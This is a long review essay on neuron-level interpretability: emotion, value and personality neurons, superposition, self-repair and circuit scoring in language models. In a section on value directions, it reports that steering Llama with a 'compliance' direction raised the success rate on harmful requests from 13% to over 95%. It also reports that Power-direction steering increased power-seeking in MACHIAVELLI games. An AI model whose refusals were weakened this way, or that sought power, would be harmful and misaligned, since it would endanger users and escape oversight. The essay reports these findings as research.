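Neurons can certainly be redundant. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them had almost no effect, but removing all six changed the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. The predictions also mostly stayed the same when the researchers kept only these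 six and four neurons that are important for a large share of all text, and removed the rest of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in those layers.

Evidence for backups is strong when removing components one at a time has little effect but removing them together has a large one. Lee and colleagues got a null result after removing all 1,320 happiness neurons at once, so any backups must have been outside that set. Even if redundancy explains the result, the entropy rule missed neurons that can perform the same function without the ones it chose.

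Other work offers weak evidence that happiness is unusually spread out. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) examined a multilingual model they had trained to classify emotions. Among the 768 numbers in one layer's output, sadness produced a few sharp peaks and joy produced many moderate ones. But they acknowledge that they did not test the effect of removing any of these numbers, and the classifier was not very accurate.

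The evidence for a faulty search is stronger, though it comes from speech models. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) compared selection rules in three models that take speech as input and answer in text. Each rule selected 0.5% of the neurons, using the same records of how often each neuron fired. One was the entropy rule. Another, the contrastive margin, takes a neuron's firing rate for each emotion and subtracts the second-highest rate from the highest. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, after switching off the neurons for one emotion.

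| Model | Random neurons | Entropy rule, same emotion | Entropy rule, other emotions | Margin rule, same emotion | Margin rule, other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +0.3 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −11.7 | +0.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −0.1 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −14.6 | +0.7 |

In two of the three models, masking the neurons chosen by the entropy rule had almost no effect, but the same amount of masking with the margin rule did have an effect. Someone who had tried only the entropy rule might have attributed its weak result to redundancy.

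The rules can favor different neurons. Suppose neuron A fires on 0.02% of angry tokens and no others, while neuron B fires on 60% of angry tokens and 40% of the rest. A has an entropy of zero, the best possible score, while B has 1.78, close to the worst possible 1.79. The margin rule favors B, which has a margin of 0.20 compared with A's 0.0002. A fires so rarely that switching it off can hardly matter, but Lee and colleagues describe no minimum firing rate that would exclude neurons like it.

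Amplifying the neurons helps to separate the two explanations. Backups can hide the effect of removing a happiness neuron, but amplifying that neuron should still push the model towards "happiness". When Zhao and colleagues amplified each set, the margin rule's neurons raised accuracy on their own emotion by 1.9 to 3.4 points, while the entropy rule's neurons changed it by between −0.4 and +1.1. So in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, the entropy rule's neurons had little effect whether they were removed or amplified, which backups can't easily explain.

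Zhao and colleagues studied emotion in speech, and text models may store emotions differently. When they switched off the neurons chosen by the margin rule, accuracy on the other emotions rose slightly in all three models, as would happen if the models had only become less likely to give one answer. They shuffled the numbering of the answer options for every question, so the neurons can't just have favoured a particular option number. A follow-up across languages, *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), gives less reason to think that emotion neurons are general. Among the sets that combined neurons across languages, the neurons on which the languages agreed had the weakest effect in three of four models, and in one of them the effect had the wrong sign.

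### Is zero a fair way to switch a neuron off?

Neither explanation accounts well for masking that improves accuracy, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers one that might. The paper studied how four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Of 81 other units that these neurons could influence, 52 acted as counterweights. A counterweight normally pushes against the verdict in proportion to the signal from the main neurons, so it pushes less when that signal weakens. This can look like a backup switching on. If a search for emotion neurons picked up counterweights, masking them would raise accuracy.

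Ahmad and colleagues also argue that zero is an arbitrary value. They place any replacement value v on a scale, which simplifies to:

dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

Here a is the neuron's normal activation on the text, and m is halfway between a and the neuron's activation on a matched text of the opposite kind. A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 turns it into the signal for the opposite kind.

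Suppose a neuron shared by anger and disgust has an activation of 2.2 on disgusted text and 1.8 on angry text, so m is 2. Zeroing it gives a dose of −2 / 0.2, or −10, on disgusted text and −2 / −0.2, or +10, on angry text. In both cases, the result is a hugely exaggerated signal for anger. If the model uses the difference between 2.2 and 1.8 to tell the two emotions apart, zeroing many such neurons would severely reduce its accuracy on disgust and slightly improve it on anger.

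Lee and colleagues saw just this pattern in the 8B model, where the two emotions shared many of their neurons. The match may be a coincidence, since Ahmad and colleagues tested only true/false judgements and their rule holds reliably only for doses between −1 and 1. An easy check would be to set the shared neurons to their midpoint instead of zero, which would remove the difference between anger and disgust without exaggerating either. If disgust still collapsed and anger no longer improved, there would be stronger evidence that these neurons carry the distinction.

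A similar experiment could settle the happiness result. A researcher would mask the original happiness neurons (set A), search the masked model for neurons whose removal now lowers accuracy on happiness (set B), and then test both sets on new dialogues.

| Explanation | Mask A | Mask B | Mask A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup for A | No change | No change | Large fall |
| A was the wrong set | No change | Large fall | About the same as for B alone |
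| No small set is necessary | No change | No change | Little change |

The same masks should leave the other five emotions mostly intact, and masking equally influential neurons chosen without reference to emotion should harm happiness much less. These two checks are needed because a large B could produce the result in the first or second row simply by damaging the model.

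## Can values and personality traits be located in neurons?

A researcher who masks disgust neurons can check the model's answers against labelled dialogues, but questions that test a model's values have no correct answers. If a user asks whether to leave a secure job for a risky one, neither yes nor no is wrong, so the researcher can only judge how far the reply favours security or excitement. The results therefore depend heavily on how the researcher asks the question and who scores the reply.

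### Neurons for four types of value

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz described ten basic values and grouped them into four types: Openness to Change (independence and novelty), Self-Transcendence (concern for other people and nature), Conservation (tradition, conformity and security), and Self-Enhancement (success and power). Pleasure belongs to both Openness to Change and Self-Enhancement.

In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons behind each type of value. They used GPT-4o to build ValueInsight, a dataset of 640 descriptions of people and 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas. Half the descriptions portray someone who holds a value, and the other half someone who holds its opposite. They instructed GPT-4o not to use the value's name or its keywords, so that the search wouldn't simply find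 neurons for a word like "tradition".

They told the model to adopt the outlook in a description and answer a question. They then scored each neuron by comparing the two kinds of description:

δ = p⁺ − p⁻

Here p⁺ is the share of prompts describing the value on which the neuron's activations add up to a positive number, and p⁻ is the same share for prompts describing its opposite. Neurons were kept if their δ was at least 0.03 in either direction. This threshold is low. A neuron that is positive on 53% of one kind of prompt and 49% of the other passes, but guessing from it which kind the model had read would be right only 52% of the time. Even so, fewer than 0.4% of the neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B passed, most of them around the 15th of its 32 layers.

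Comparing opposite prompts should cancel out neurons that only help with role-play, because both prompts tell the model to play a part. But the paper's formula adds up activations over the prompt, so a neuron could qualify by reacting to mentions of travel and danger in the description, whether or not it affects the answer.

### Raising and lowering a value

Su and colleagues say that switching off value neurons would be "meaningless", without explaining why. Their reasoning may be that a value has two ends, so it makes more sense to push the model towards one end and see whether it moves. To strengthen a value, they change its neurons as follows:

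new activation = old activation × (1 + γδ)

With γ at 2, the setting used most often, a neuron with a δ of 0.04 becomes 8% more active. For neurons that favour the opposite value, the edit sets every positive activation to zero. This half of the edit is a partial deletion, and it may well have the larger effect. Testing the two halves separately would show whether it does.

A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they expressed the value. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ValueInsight questions per type, alongside the best result from three other methods of choosing neurons, none designed for values.

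| Value type | Strengthened | Strengthened, best other method | Weakened | Weakened, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to Change | 4.68 | 4.42 | 2.21 | 2.35 |
| Self-Transcendence | 4.60 | 4.30 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| Conservation | 4.15 | 3.85 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| Self-Enhancement | 4.08 | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

The edits move the answers by more than two points on a four-point range, but the other methods move them at least three-quarters as far. The paper doesn't report how much the sets of neurons overlap, so it's unclear whether the methods find many of the same neurons or whether quite different neurons can shift the same value. It also reports each set's effect only on the value it was selected for, so the Conservation neurons might change the answers about success just as much.

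Editing random neurons had little effect, but this may be weaker evidence than usual that the chosen neurons matter. In the formula, the size of the change depends on δ, and most random neurons have a δ near zero. If the random neurons kept their own δ, the edits barely changed them. The paper says only that they received the same manipulations.

Su and colleagues repeated the test on two existing sets of questions, including the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), in which people say how much they resemble a described person. Across four models, four methods and four value types, the PVQ score after strengthening is always 0.12 to 0.15 below the ValueInsight score. Different questions would normally produce more varied gaps, and they don't explain the pattern, so it is hard to count the PVQ result as independent confirmation.

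### Values with and without instructions

A model may favour achievement because of its training or because the prompt tells it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, 2026) called the first case intrinsic and the second prompted, and asked whether both rely on the same parts of the model. They collected 26,334 real user questions and generated answers with and without an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer expressed the value. For each value, they subtracted the average residual stream activation of answers that didn't express it from the average for answers that did. They did this separately with and without the instruction, which gave a prompted direction and an intrinsic direction.

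Han and colleagues projected each neuron's output vector onto the plane defined by the two directions and kept the 15% of neurons with the longest projections. They called a neuron shared if its projection lay within 30° of the axis the two directions have in common. If it lay within 30° of the axis that separates them, they called the neuron intrinsic-only or prompted-only, depending on which side it was on.

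Shared neurons were the largest of the three groups at every threshold tested in Qwen2.5-7B. Output vectors pointing in random directions would fall into the three groups equally often, so this is some evidence of a common mechanism. The size of the overlap is less clear, because the count of shared neurons ranged from 5,663 to 36,929 depending on the threshold. The lower count must combine neurons for several values, since the strictest filter keeps only about 5,300 per value.

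They chose the neurons using only English text, then tested their effects by multiplying the activations by seven in Qwen2.5-7B and by two in the other models. The table shows the average change in the target value's score on the PVQ, which uses a six-point scale.

| Model | Neurons amplified | English | Average of Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Shared | +1.28 | +1.48 |
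| Qwen2.5-7B | Intrinsic-only | +0.03 | +0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted-only | +0.66 | +0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shared | +1.07 | +0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Intrinsic-only | +0.43 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted-only | +0.59 | +0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Shared | +0.34 | −0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Intrinsic-only | +0.35 | −0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Prompted-only | +0.39 | −0.57 |

The shared neurons work best in Qwen2.5-7B. In the smallest model, all three groups have a small intended effect in English but the opposite effect on average in the other languages, with a fall of about 1.5 points in Korean. The table doesn't include a comparison with random neurons, which matters most for Qwen2.5-7B because multiplying activations by seven is a drastic change.

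Han and colleagues also conclude that the intrinsic-only part makes answers more varied, while the prompted-only part makes the model more compliant. The evidence for variety comes from steering Qwen2.5-7B with the part of each direction that doesn't overlap with the other. With the intrinsic-only part, 40% of the two-word sequences in the answers were distinct, compared with 20% for the prompted-only part. When they used neurons instead of directions, the difference almost disappeared, at 43% for intrinsic-only and 44% for prompted-only.

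The compliance result also comes from a direction, the average difference between the prompted and intrinsic directions. Adding it to Llama, together with a prompt that encouraged harmful answers, raised the success rate on one set of harmful requests from 13% to more than 95%. But it also cut Llama's accuracy on simple instructions, such as those about keywords and formatting, from 30% to 15%, so "weaker refusal" may be a better label than "compliance".

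The design may partly explain why compliance appears at all. When an answer doesn't express the value the prompt asks for, the model has also failed to follow the instruction, so comparing those answers with the successful ones captures differences in obedience as well as in the value.

### Charity, and sentences that begin with "I"

Han and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each neuron from the ten text excerpts that activated it most strongly. For Universalism, Schwartz's term for concern for all people and nature, the list for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a prompted-only neuron that responds to charitable acts and community support. It also includes a shared neuron that responds to sentences beginning with "This" or "I". Both could qualify because the selection uses only a neuron's output vector, not what makes it fire.

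The "This" or "I" neuron is in the model's second layer, where the model has done little to combine words into larger meanings. The value direction at that layer probably reflects the answers' vocabulary more than their values. If answers that express Universalism more often contain phrases like "I believe" or "This matters", the direction would include these sentence openings, and the neuron could align with it. The neuron would then contribute to how the model talks about values. The match could also be accidental, or the neuron might have another role at lower activations that ten excerpts wouldn't show.

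Subject matter can affect the directions in the same way, because the two sets of answers aren't matched by question. In the paper's example for Achievement, the answer that expresses the value gives advice on getting a higher salary, while the answer that doesn't is about how to stop measuring self-worth by productivity. A direction built from such pairs could partly represent the topic of careers.

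Other entries are harder to connect with a value. One of Llama's shared neurons for Achievement responds to Scorpion, a character in the *Mortal Kombat* video games. In Qwen2.5-7B, Conformity and Power have the same three shared neurons, although Conformity is about restraint and Power is about control over people. These neurons respond to approval and caution, to intervals such as "monthly", and to criticism. Unless the table contains a mistake, they aren't specific to either value.

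Some neurons fit their value well, such as a prompted-only Tradition neuron that responds to legacy and the preservation of history. But only 8.7% of neurons that passed the strictest filter, and 5.0% of those that passed the loosest, had a recognisable connection with values. The paper's text describes a shared Security neuron that responds to risk and safety, but the three shared Security neurons in its table respond to names of organisations, other proper nouns, and things that exceed a limit.

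Han and colleagues' strongest argument that they have found values is based on how the ten shared directions relate to one another. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with similar values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions' fit to the theory's four broad groups was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. But random directions scored 0.56, because the method rotates and rescales the points to fit as well as possible. For the ten separate values, Llama scored 0.254 and random directions scored 0.247.

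### Neurons for personality traits

The standard scheme in personality research is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) searched for neurons behind these traits. Their work came before Su and colleagues' study of values and used a similar comparison of opposites. They built a dataset called PersonalityBench, found neurons that distinguish the two ends of each trait, and changed those neurons' activations to make the model show more or less of that trait. They report that this works about as well as fine-tuning, which retrains the model to show the trait.

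The method matches fine-tuning without any retraining, which is impressive and may be all a designer of fictional characters wants. But this doesn't establish that the neurons represent extraversion, because a model can sound extraverted by using more exclamation marks and talking about parties.

*DPN-LE* (2026) chooses personality neurons more strictly. A neuron's entry in a trait's steering vector must be among the largest 0.5%, and its activations on high-trait and low-trait samples must differ by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The study treats neurons that pass only the first test as noise. If the activations followed bell curves of equal width, a neuron at the second threshold could tell high-trait from low-trait samples about 66% of the time. That is far from reliable, but much better than the 52% accuracy that can satisfy Su and colleagues' rule.

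A trait's neurons may also depend on the situation. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) used PersonalityBench to locate neurons separately for different topics, and found that their number and distribution across layers varied. Similarly, different questions about one fact can select different neurons. Some variation would be reasonable, since a person can be talkative with friends and quiet at work, but it makes a fixed list of extraversion neurons less plausible.

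### Values, or answers about values?

Su and colleagues themselves argue that the PVQ often fails to reveal what a model values. One portrait describes a woman who wants a lot of money and expensive things, and a model can rate its resemblance to her without choosing between money and something else. Another problem is that each portrait describes someone who holds a value, so a neuron that made the model say "like me" more often would raise its score on all ten values. Translating the questionnaire into Korean wouldn't expose this, because the same habit could carry over. A better check would be to test whether amplifying the neurons for Security lowers the score for Stimulation, which conflicts with Security in Schwartz's theory.

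Personality studies have the same problem. *DPN-LE* measures success on a 300-item personality questionnaire, and *Psychological Concept Neurons* uses questionnaire items to define the traits. A neuron that passes these tests could be responding to the kind of statement people make about themselves rather than to the trait itself.

Han and colleagues tested directions in Qwen2.5-7B with the PVQ's fixed options and with free-form answers, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. The intrinsic directions raised scores by 35% of the available range with fixed options, but by only 10% with free-form answers. The prompted directions raised them by 44% and 10%. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but much of the effect on a questionnaire may not carry over into ordinary text.

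A model is less able to pass a test made of dilemmas just by agreeing. Han and colleagues wrote 2,973 dilemmas and found that amplifying value neurons could make the answers express the target value more strongly. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer or the unedited model's answer expressed the value more strongly, so an answer can win through emphasis alone. In one example, a manager must decide whether to ask a struggling employee to work overtime. The original answer already suggests flexible hours and a lighter workload. The answer after amplification recommends much the same, but begins by saying that the manager should not ask the employee to work overtime. Recording only whether the model recommends overtime would distinguish a change of decision from a change of tone.

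The most direct test of behaviour used *MACHIAVELLI*, a collection of text adventure games that tracks how often a player seeks power or acts unethically. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along the Power directions increased power-seeking by 7–11%, and steering along the Benevolence directions reduced it by about 3%. These effects are modest, but they were measured in the model's choices rather than its self-descriptions. Han and colleagues ran this test only with directions. Repeating it with the value neurons, and with equally influential neurons chosen without reference to values as a control, would show whether the value neurons affect choices as well as self-descriptions.

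## Why might a broad concept be spread over many neurons?

The searches for emotion and value neurons mostly returned hundreds or thousands of neurons. This is weak evidence that these concepts are spread out, because many of the selection rules keep a fixed percentage of neurons and would return as many for any concept. There are also theoretical reasons to expect a concept to be spread out, but several of them are only reasons to doubt that a single neuron could represent it, and a fixed set of neurons still might.

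### Storing more features than dimensions

The best-known reason is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough to show how it works. Each network compresses a list of features, x, into a shorter vector, h, and then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero.

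One network had only two dimensions for five features of varying importance, meaning how heavily an error on each feature counted in training. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

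Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72° apart as seen from the centre. The table shows the values the network would read back before adding the constant and applying the ReLU, if every direction had length 1.

| Feature | Angle | Only feature 1 present | Features 1 and 3 present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
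| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is present, its two neighbours also seem slightly present, at cos 72° = 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative values, and adding a constant of −0.31 would remove the neighbours' false signals, but it would also lower the correct value from 1 to 0.69. When features 1 and 3 are both present, feature 2 has the strongest reading even though it is absent.

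Such mistakes are tolerable when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. If each of the five features appears in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about 8% of inputs, compared with about 81% if each appears in half of inputs.

The pentagon concerns dimensions, so to study neurons, Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to h, which makes each of its entries a neuron. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented only one feature when features were present at least half the time. When features were present 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons.

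If ten features are each represented by a different pair of five neurons, each neuron serves four features. A neuron would fire on every instance of any one of its features, so its recall for that feature would be 1, but its precision would be only about 0.25 if the four were equally common and seldom coincided. The pair, however, would identify the feature well. Superposition therefore counts against claims about single neurons, but it is compatible with a small fixed set of neurons representing a concept.

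A fixed set of neurons is harder to test when features share neurons. Setting both neurons of a pair to zero would remove the intended feature, but it would also remove one of the two neurons for six of the other nine features. Even if a researcher found exactly the right neurons for hate, ablating them could fail a test of specificity.

In another toy network, which computed the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would appear to reflect a single feature and its weaker ones a mix, as with Oikarinen and Weng's neuron for snow and dogs.

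### Common features get more room

Broad concepts need not be in superposition. In the toy models, important and frequent features were the most likely to get their own dimension or neuron. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five equally important features in a pentagon more common, the other four moved away from it. When they made it about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution left it out.

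A broad concept is at least as common as any of its instances. Suppose slurs, threats and dehumanising comparisons each occur in one passage in a thousand, and never in the same passage. Hateful language then occurs in three passages in a thousand. If only frequency mattered, hateful language would be more likely to get its own neuron than any particular slur. But the narrower concepts may be more important, since knowing that a passage contains a threat may help to predict the next word more than knowing only that it is hateful.

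Neuroscientists have a related dispute about "grandmother cells", hypothetical brain cells that each stand for one person or thing. Elhage and colleagues draw on this literature only to separate two meanings of "distributed". Suppose a network has to represent sixteen items, made up of four shapes in four colours. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each item, such as the red triangle. The network could also use eight neurons, one for each shape and one for each colour, or four neurons whose on-off patterns give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. In the eight-neuron version, the broad category "red" has its own neuron, while the narrower category "red triangle" is spread over two.

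Being broad is different from being abstract, though, and abstract features may be rarer. Later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have a larger share of polysemantic neurons than earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues suggest that later layers detect higher-level features, such as a dog's floppy ear, which occur less often than simple edges.

They also say it is very unclear what generalises from their toy networks to real ones. They expect the mixture of single-feature and polysemantic neurons to carry over, but are much less sure about the geometry. Real neurons may be polysemantic for other reasons too. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues, who argue that polysemantic neurons can arise incidentally in a network with enough room for every feature. So if a hate neuron also fired on text about cookery, that would not show that the model had run out of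 room.

### A broad concept as a union of narrow ones

Slurs, threats and dehumanising comparisons use different words and lead to different replies, so a model could have neurons for each of them and none for hate in general. The ethnicity neurons that Liu and colleagues found in BERT are consistent with this, since the sets for different pairs of ethnic groups hardly overlapped. Kavuri and colleagues can't tell whether the same is true of hate, because they averaged all their hateful comments into one vector.

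Elhage and colleagues studied when related features merge. They gave a two-dimensional network three pairs of features, with the two features in each pair always appearing together. When the features were present less than about 5% of the time, the network kept all six separate, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, the pairs merged one by one, until all three had merged when features were present between 25% and 50% of the time. The direction for a merged pair was (a + b)/√2, which records how much of the pair is present but not which member.

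By analogy, a general direction for hate might form from kinds of hateful language that usually occur together. In these networks, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. If the same happened to crude slurs and politely worded contempt, averaging over examples of both could cancel out their directions. But these networks only had to rebuild their input, so detecting that two features had similar meanings didn't help them, though it might help a language model.

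A later neuron can also be broad even when the neurons in an earlier layer are narrow. Suppose one neuron detects slurs, another threats and a third dehumanising comparisons, and their output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A later neuron whose input vector is the sum of these vectors receives an input of 1 whichever of the three neurons is active. With a constant of −0.5, it fires when any of them is active and doesn't fire when none is, so it detects all three kinds of content.

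Training would produce that neuron only if grouping the three were useful, as it is in a chat model that has learned to refuse all of them. But the same neuron might also fire on requests for bomb-making instructions, and then "something to refuse" would be a better label than "hate".

If a broad concept is made up of many narrower ones and is open-ended, a fixed set of neurons may not cover it. People coin new insults and code words, and nobody could list every kind of unfairness. Neurons selected using examples of rigged exams and biased judges might miss a sibling getting a larger slice of cake. Researchers could test this by selecting neurons using only slurs and threats, then checking whether they also detect dehumanising comparisons. If they did, the set would capture something beyond the kinds of text used to select it.

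### When other parts make up for a loss

Redundancy affects what ablation can show. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and is therefore an obvious possible cause of redundancy.

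Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with individual attention heads and ordinary text. They measured a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the model's score for the correct next token. They then replaced that output with the head's output on unrelated text and measured how far the score really fell:

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

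If the head had been contributing 0.5 and the score fell by only 0.2, self-repair was −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and for the same head it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda argue that researchers can still often identify the important parts by ablation, because a few parts matter far more than the rest and would stand out even if self-repair made their effects look smaller. This argument is weaker for a broad concept if many neurons each contribute modestly to it.

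Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than backups. Before making a prediction, a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they call the figure a rough guide. They advise against setting a head's output to zero because this can disturb the scale especially strongly. Many searches for concept neurons also set activations to zero.

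Other self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 rather than 1. Removing the neuron as well makes no further difference, whereas removing a true backup would lower the score further.

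Ahmad and colleagues argue that counterweights like this one explain self-repair better than backups that switch on. A backup would stay at its usual level until the main signal had fallen far enough, then rise. A counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

λ is the dose of the main signal, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on it, and γ is negative for a counterweight. The researchers fitted the line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the results at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. But they studied one task, judging statements true or false, whereas Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text.

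If a neuron's direct effect is 1 and ablating it lowers the score by 0.3, both numbers are correct. The 0.3 is the relevant number for reducing hateful output, because it measures how much the intervention would achieve. But it could mislead someone who wants to know whether the neuron carries information about hate.

Self-repair can be a problem for fixed sets of neurons as well as single neurons. Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that did most on each token to compensate for the loss of one head in a small Pythia model. No neuron was on the list for more than 16% of the tokens. If the replacements for a hate neuron changed as much from sentence to sentence, no short list could include them all. But a short list is sometimes enough, as with the six neurons Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an".

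### Do single units store human concepts?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts but doubts that they store them in individual units. He defines part of a model as representing a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. These two conditions closely match selectivity and responsibility.

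He presents Olah and colleagues (2020) as perhaps the strongest supporters of the opposite view. They studied many units in image networks and generated the images that activated each unit most strongly. They concluded that units store separate concepts, that the network combines these concepts in something like logical reasoning, and that any network has to develop certain concepts to do certain tasks.

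In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the parts of photographs that activated a unit with regions that people had labelled as particular colours, textures, objects or scenes. They found units that matched each type. Their best evidence that concepts align with individual units is that the matches became worse when they rotated the network's axes, replacing each unit with a mixture of several. If the concepts had been equally easy to find along any direction, rotation would have made no difference.

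Freiesleben objects that the generated images depend on the starting image and other settings, and that people tend to see familiar concepts in them. He also finds Bau and colleagues' numbers unimpressive. They scored a match as:

IoU = area of overlap / area covered by either region

A unit needed a score of only 0.04 to count as a detector, and the best examples shown scored about 0.30. If the unit's active region and the labelled region each covered 100 pixels, a score of 0.30 would mean that about 46 pixels overlapped, rather than 30, and a score of 0.04 would mean that about 8 did. Two random regions of that size in a 10,000-pixel image would overlap by one pixel on average, so a score of 0.04 could still reflect a real association. But a unit with that score would miss 92% of the labelled region, so it would hardly represent the concept.

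In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane". In follow-up work, removing units reduced performance on the relevant class by about 8% on average and by 50% in an extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 would probably do little harm. This inference is weak because the units could be backups for each other, in which case removing a few could do little harm even if removing all of them would do a lot. The 37 units are good evidence against a single airplane neuron, but not against a set of neurons that represent airplanes together.

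His evidence on the functional role of units has another gap. He cites Donnelly and Roegiest to show that removing an apparently meaningful neuron may not matter, but they removed the sentiment neuron from a classifier's inputs, not from the language model. He also cites Leavitt and Morcos, who found that accuracy could improve when training discouraged units from specialising in one class. Networks evidently don't need specialised units, but they may still develop them when training doesn't discourage it.

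Freiesleben says he would be convinced by a network in which individual units respond to human concepts and removing those units destroys the concepts' role in prediction. Lakretz and colleagues' units for singular and plural come close to meeting this standard, at least on sentences with a distracting noun. The neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found behind true-or-false verdicts seem more abstract, but the one in Llama 3 8B could be affecting only the choice of answer word, without representing truth in general. The prompt asked for a true-or-false answer, and the neuron's output vector promotes words such as "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false".

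The view that concepts have their own units may fit image models better than language models. Elhage and colleagues mention "extremely abstract neurons" in image models for famous people, emotions and regions of the world, but say that neurons in large language models rarely seem to correspond to clean features. They treat features as directions that only sometimes line up with a neuron.

Freiesleben also thinks that networks probably learn many concepts people don't use, which would be another argument against fixed sets. For instance, noise that people can't see can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon, which suggests that it relies on features people ignore. If a language model divides up text differently from people, there may be no set of neurons that matches what people call hate. Freiesleben's evidence comes mostly from image classifiers, and he expects models that generate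 content to be more promising, because generating requires a richer set of concepts than classifying.

Whether neurons represent a socially loaded concept also depends on whose concept they have to match. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, two teams of annotators with different rules for what counts as hate have two human concepts of hate, and a set of neurons could represent one but not the other.

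## Do small groups of neurons succeed where single neurons fail?

Under superposition, a fixed set of neurons could represent a concept that no single neuron represents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case that such sets exist in language models in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that a few hundred of a model's hundreds of thousands of feed-forward neurons can account for nearly all of its performance on a simple task. Most of their tasks are far narrower than recognising hate or unfairness, but they also looked for the neurons responsible for a socially loaded judgement, the model's guess about its user's gender.

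### How to score a circuit

A circuit is the part of a model that does a particular job, described as a set of components and the connections between them. Here the components are feed-forward neurons. A neuron that matters at two tokens counts twice, so a circuit of 200 neurons may contain fewer than 200 distinct ones.

Arora and colleagues score a circuit with two opposite ablations. In one, they hold every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation and see how well the circuit does alone. In the other, they ablate only the circuit and see how well the remaining neurons do without it:

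faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one, and the brackets name the neurons that keep working normally. Suppose m is 5 for the intact model, 1 with every neuron ablated, 4.8 with only the circuit working and 1.4 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 3.8 / 4, or 0.95, and completeness is 0.4 / 4, or 0.10. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

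The second test helps with the problem of backups. If neurons outside the circuit could replace it, the model would still do well without the circuit, and completeness would stay high.

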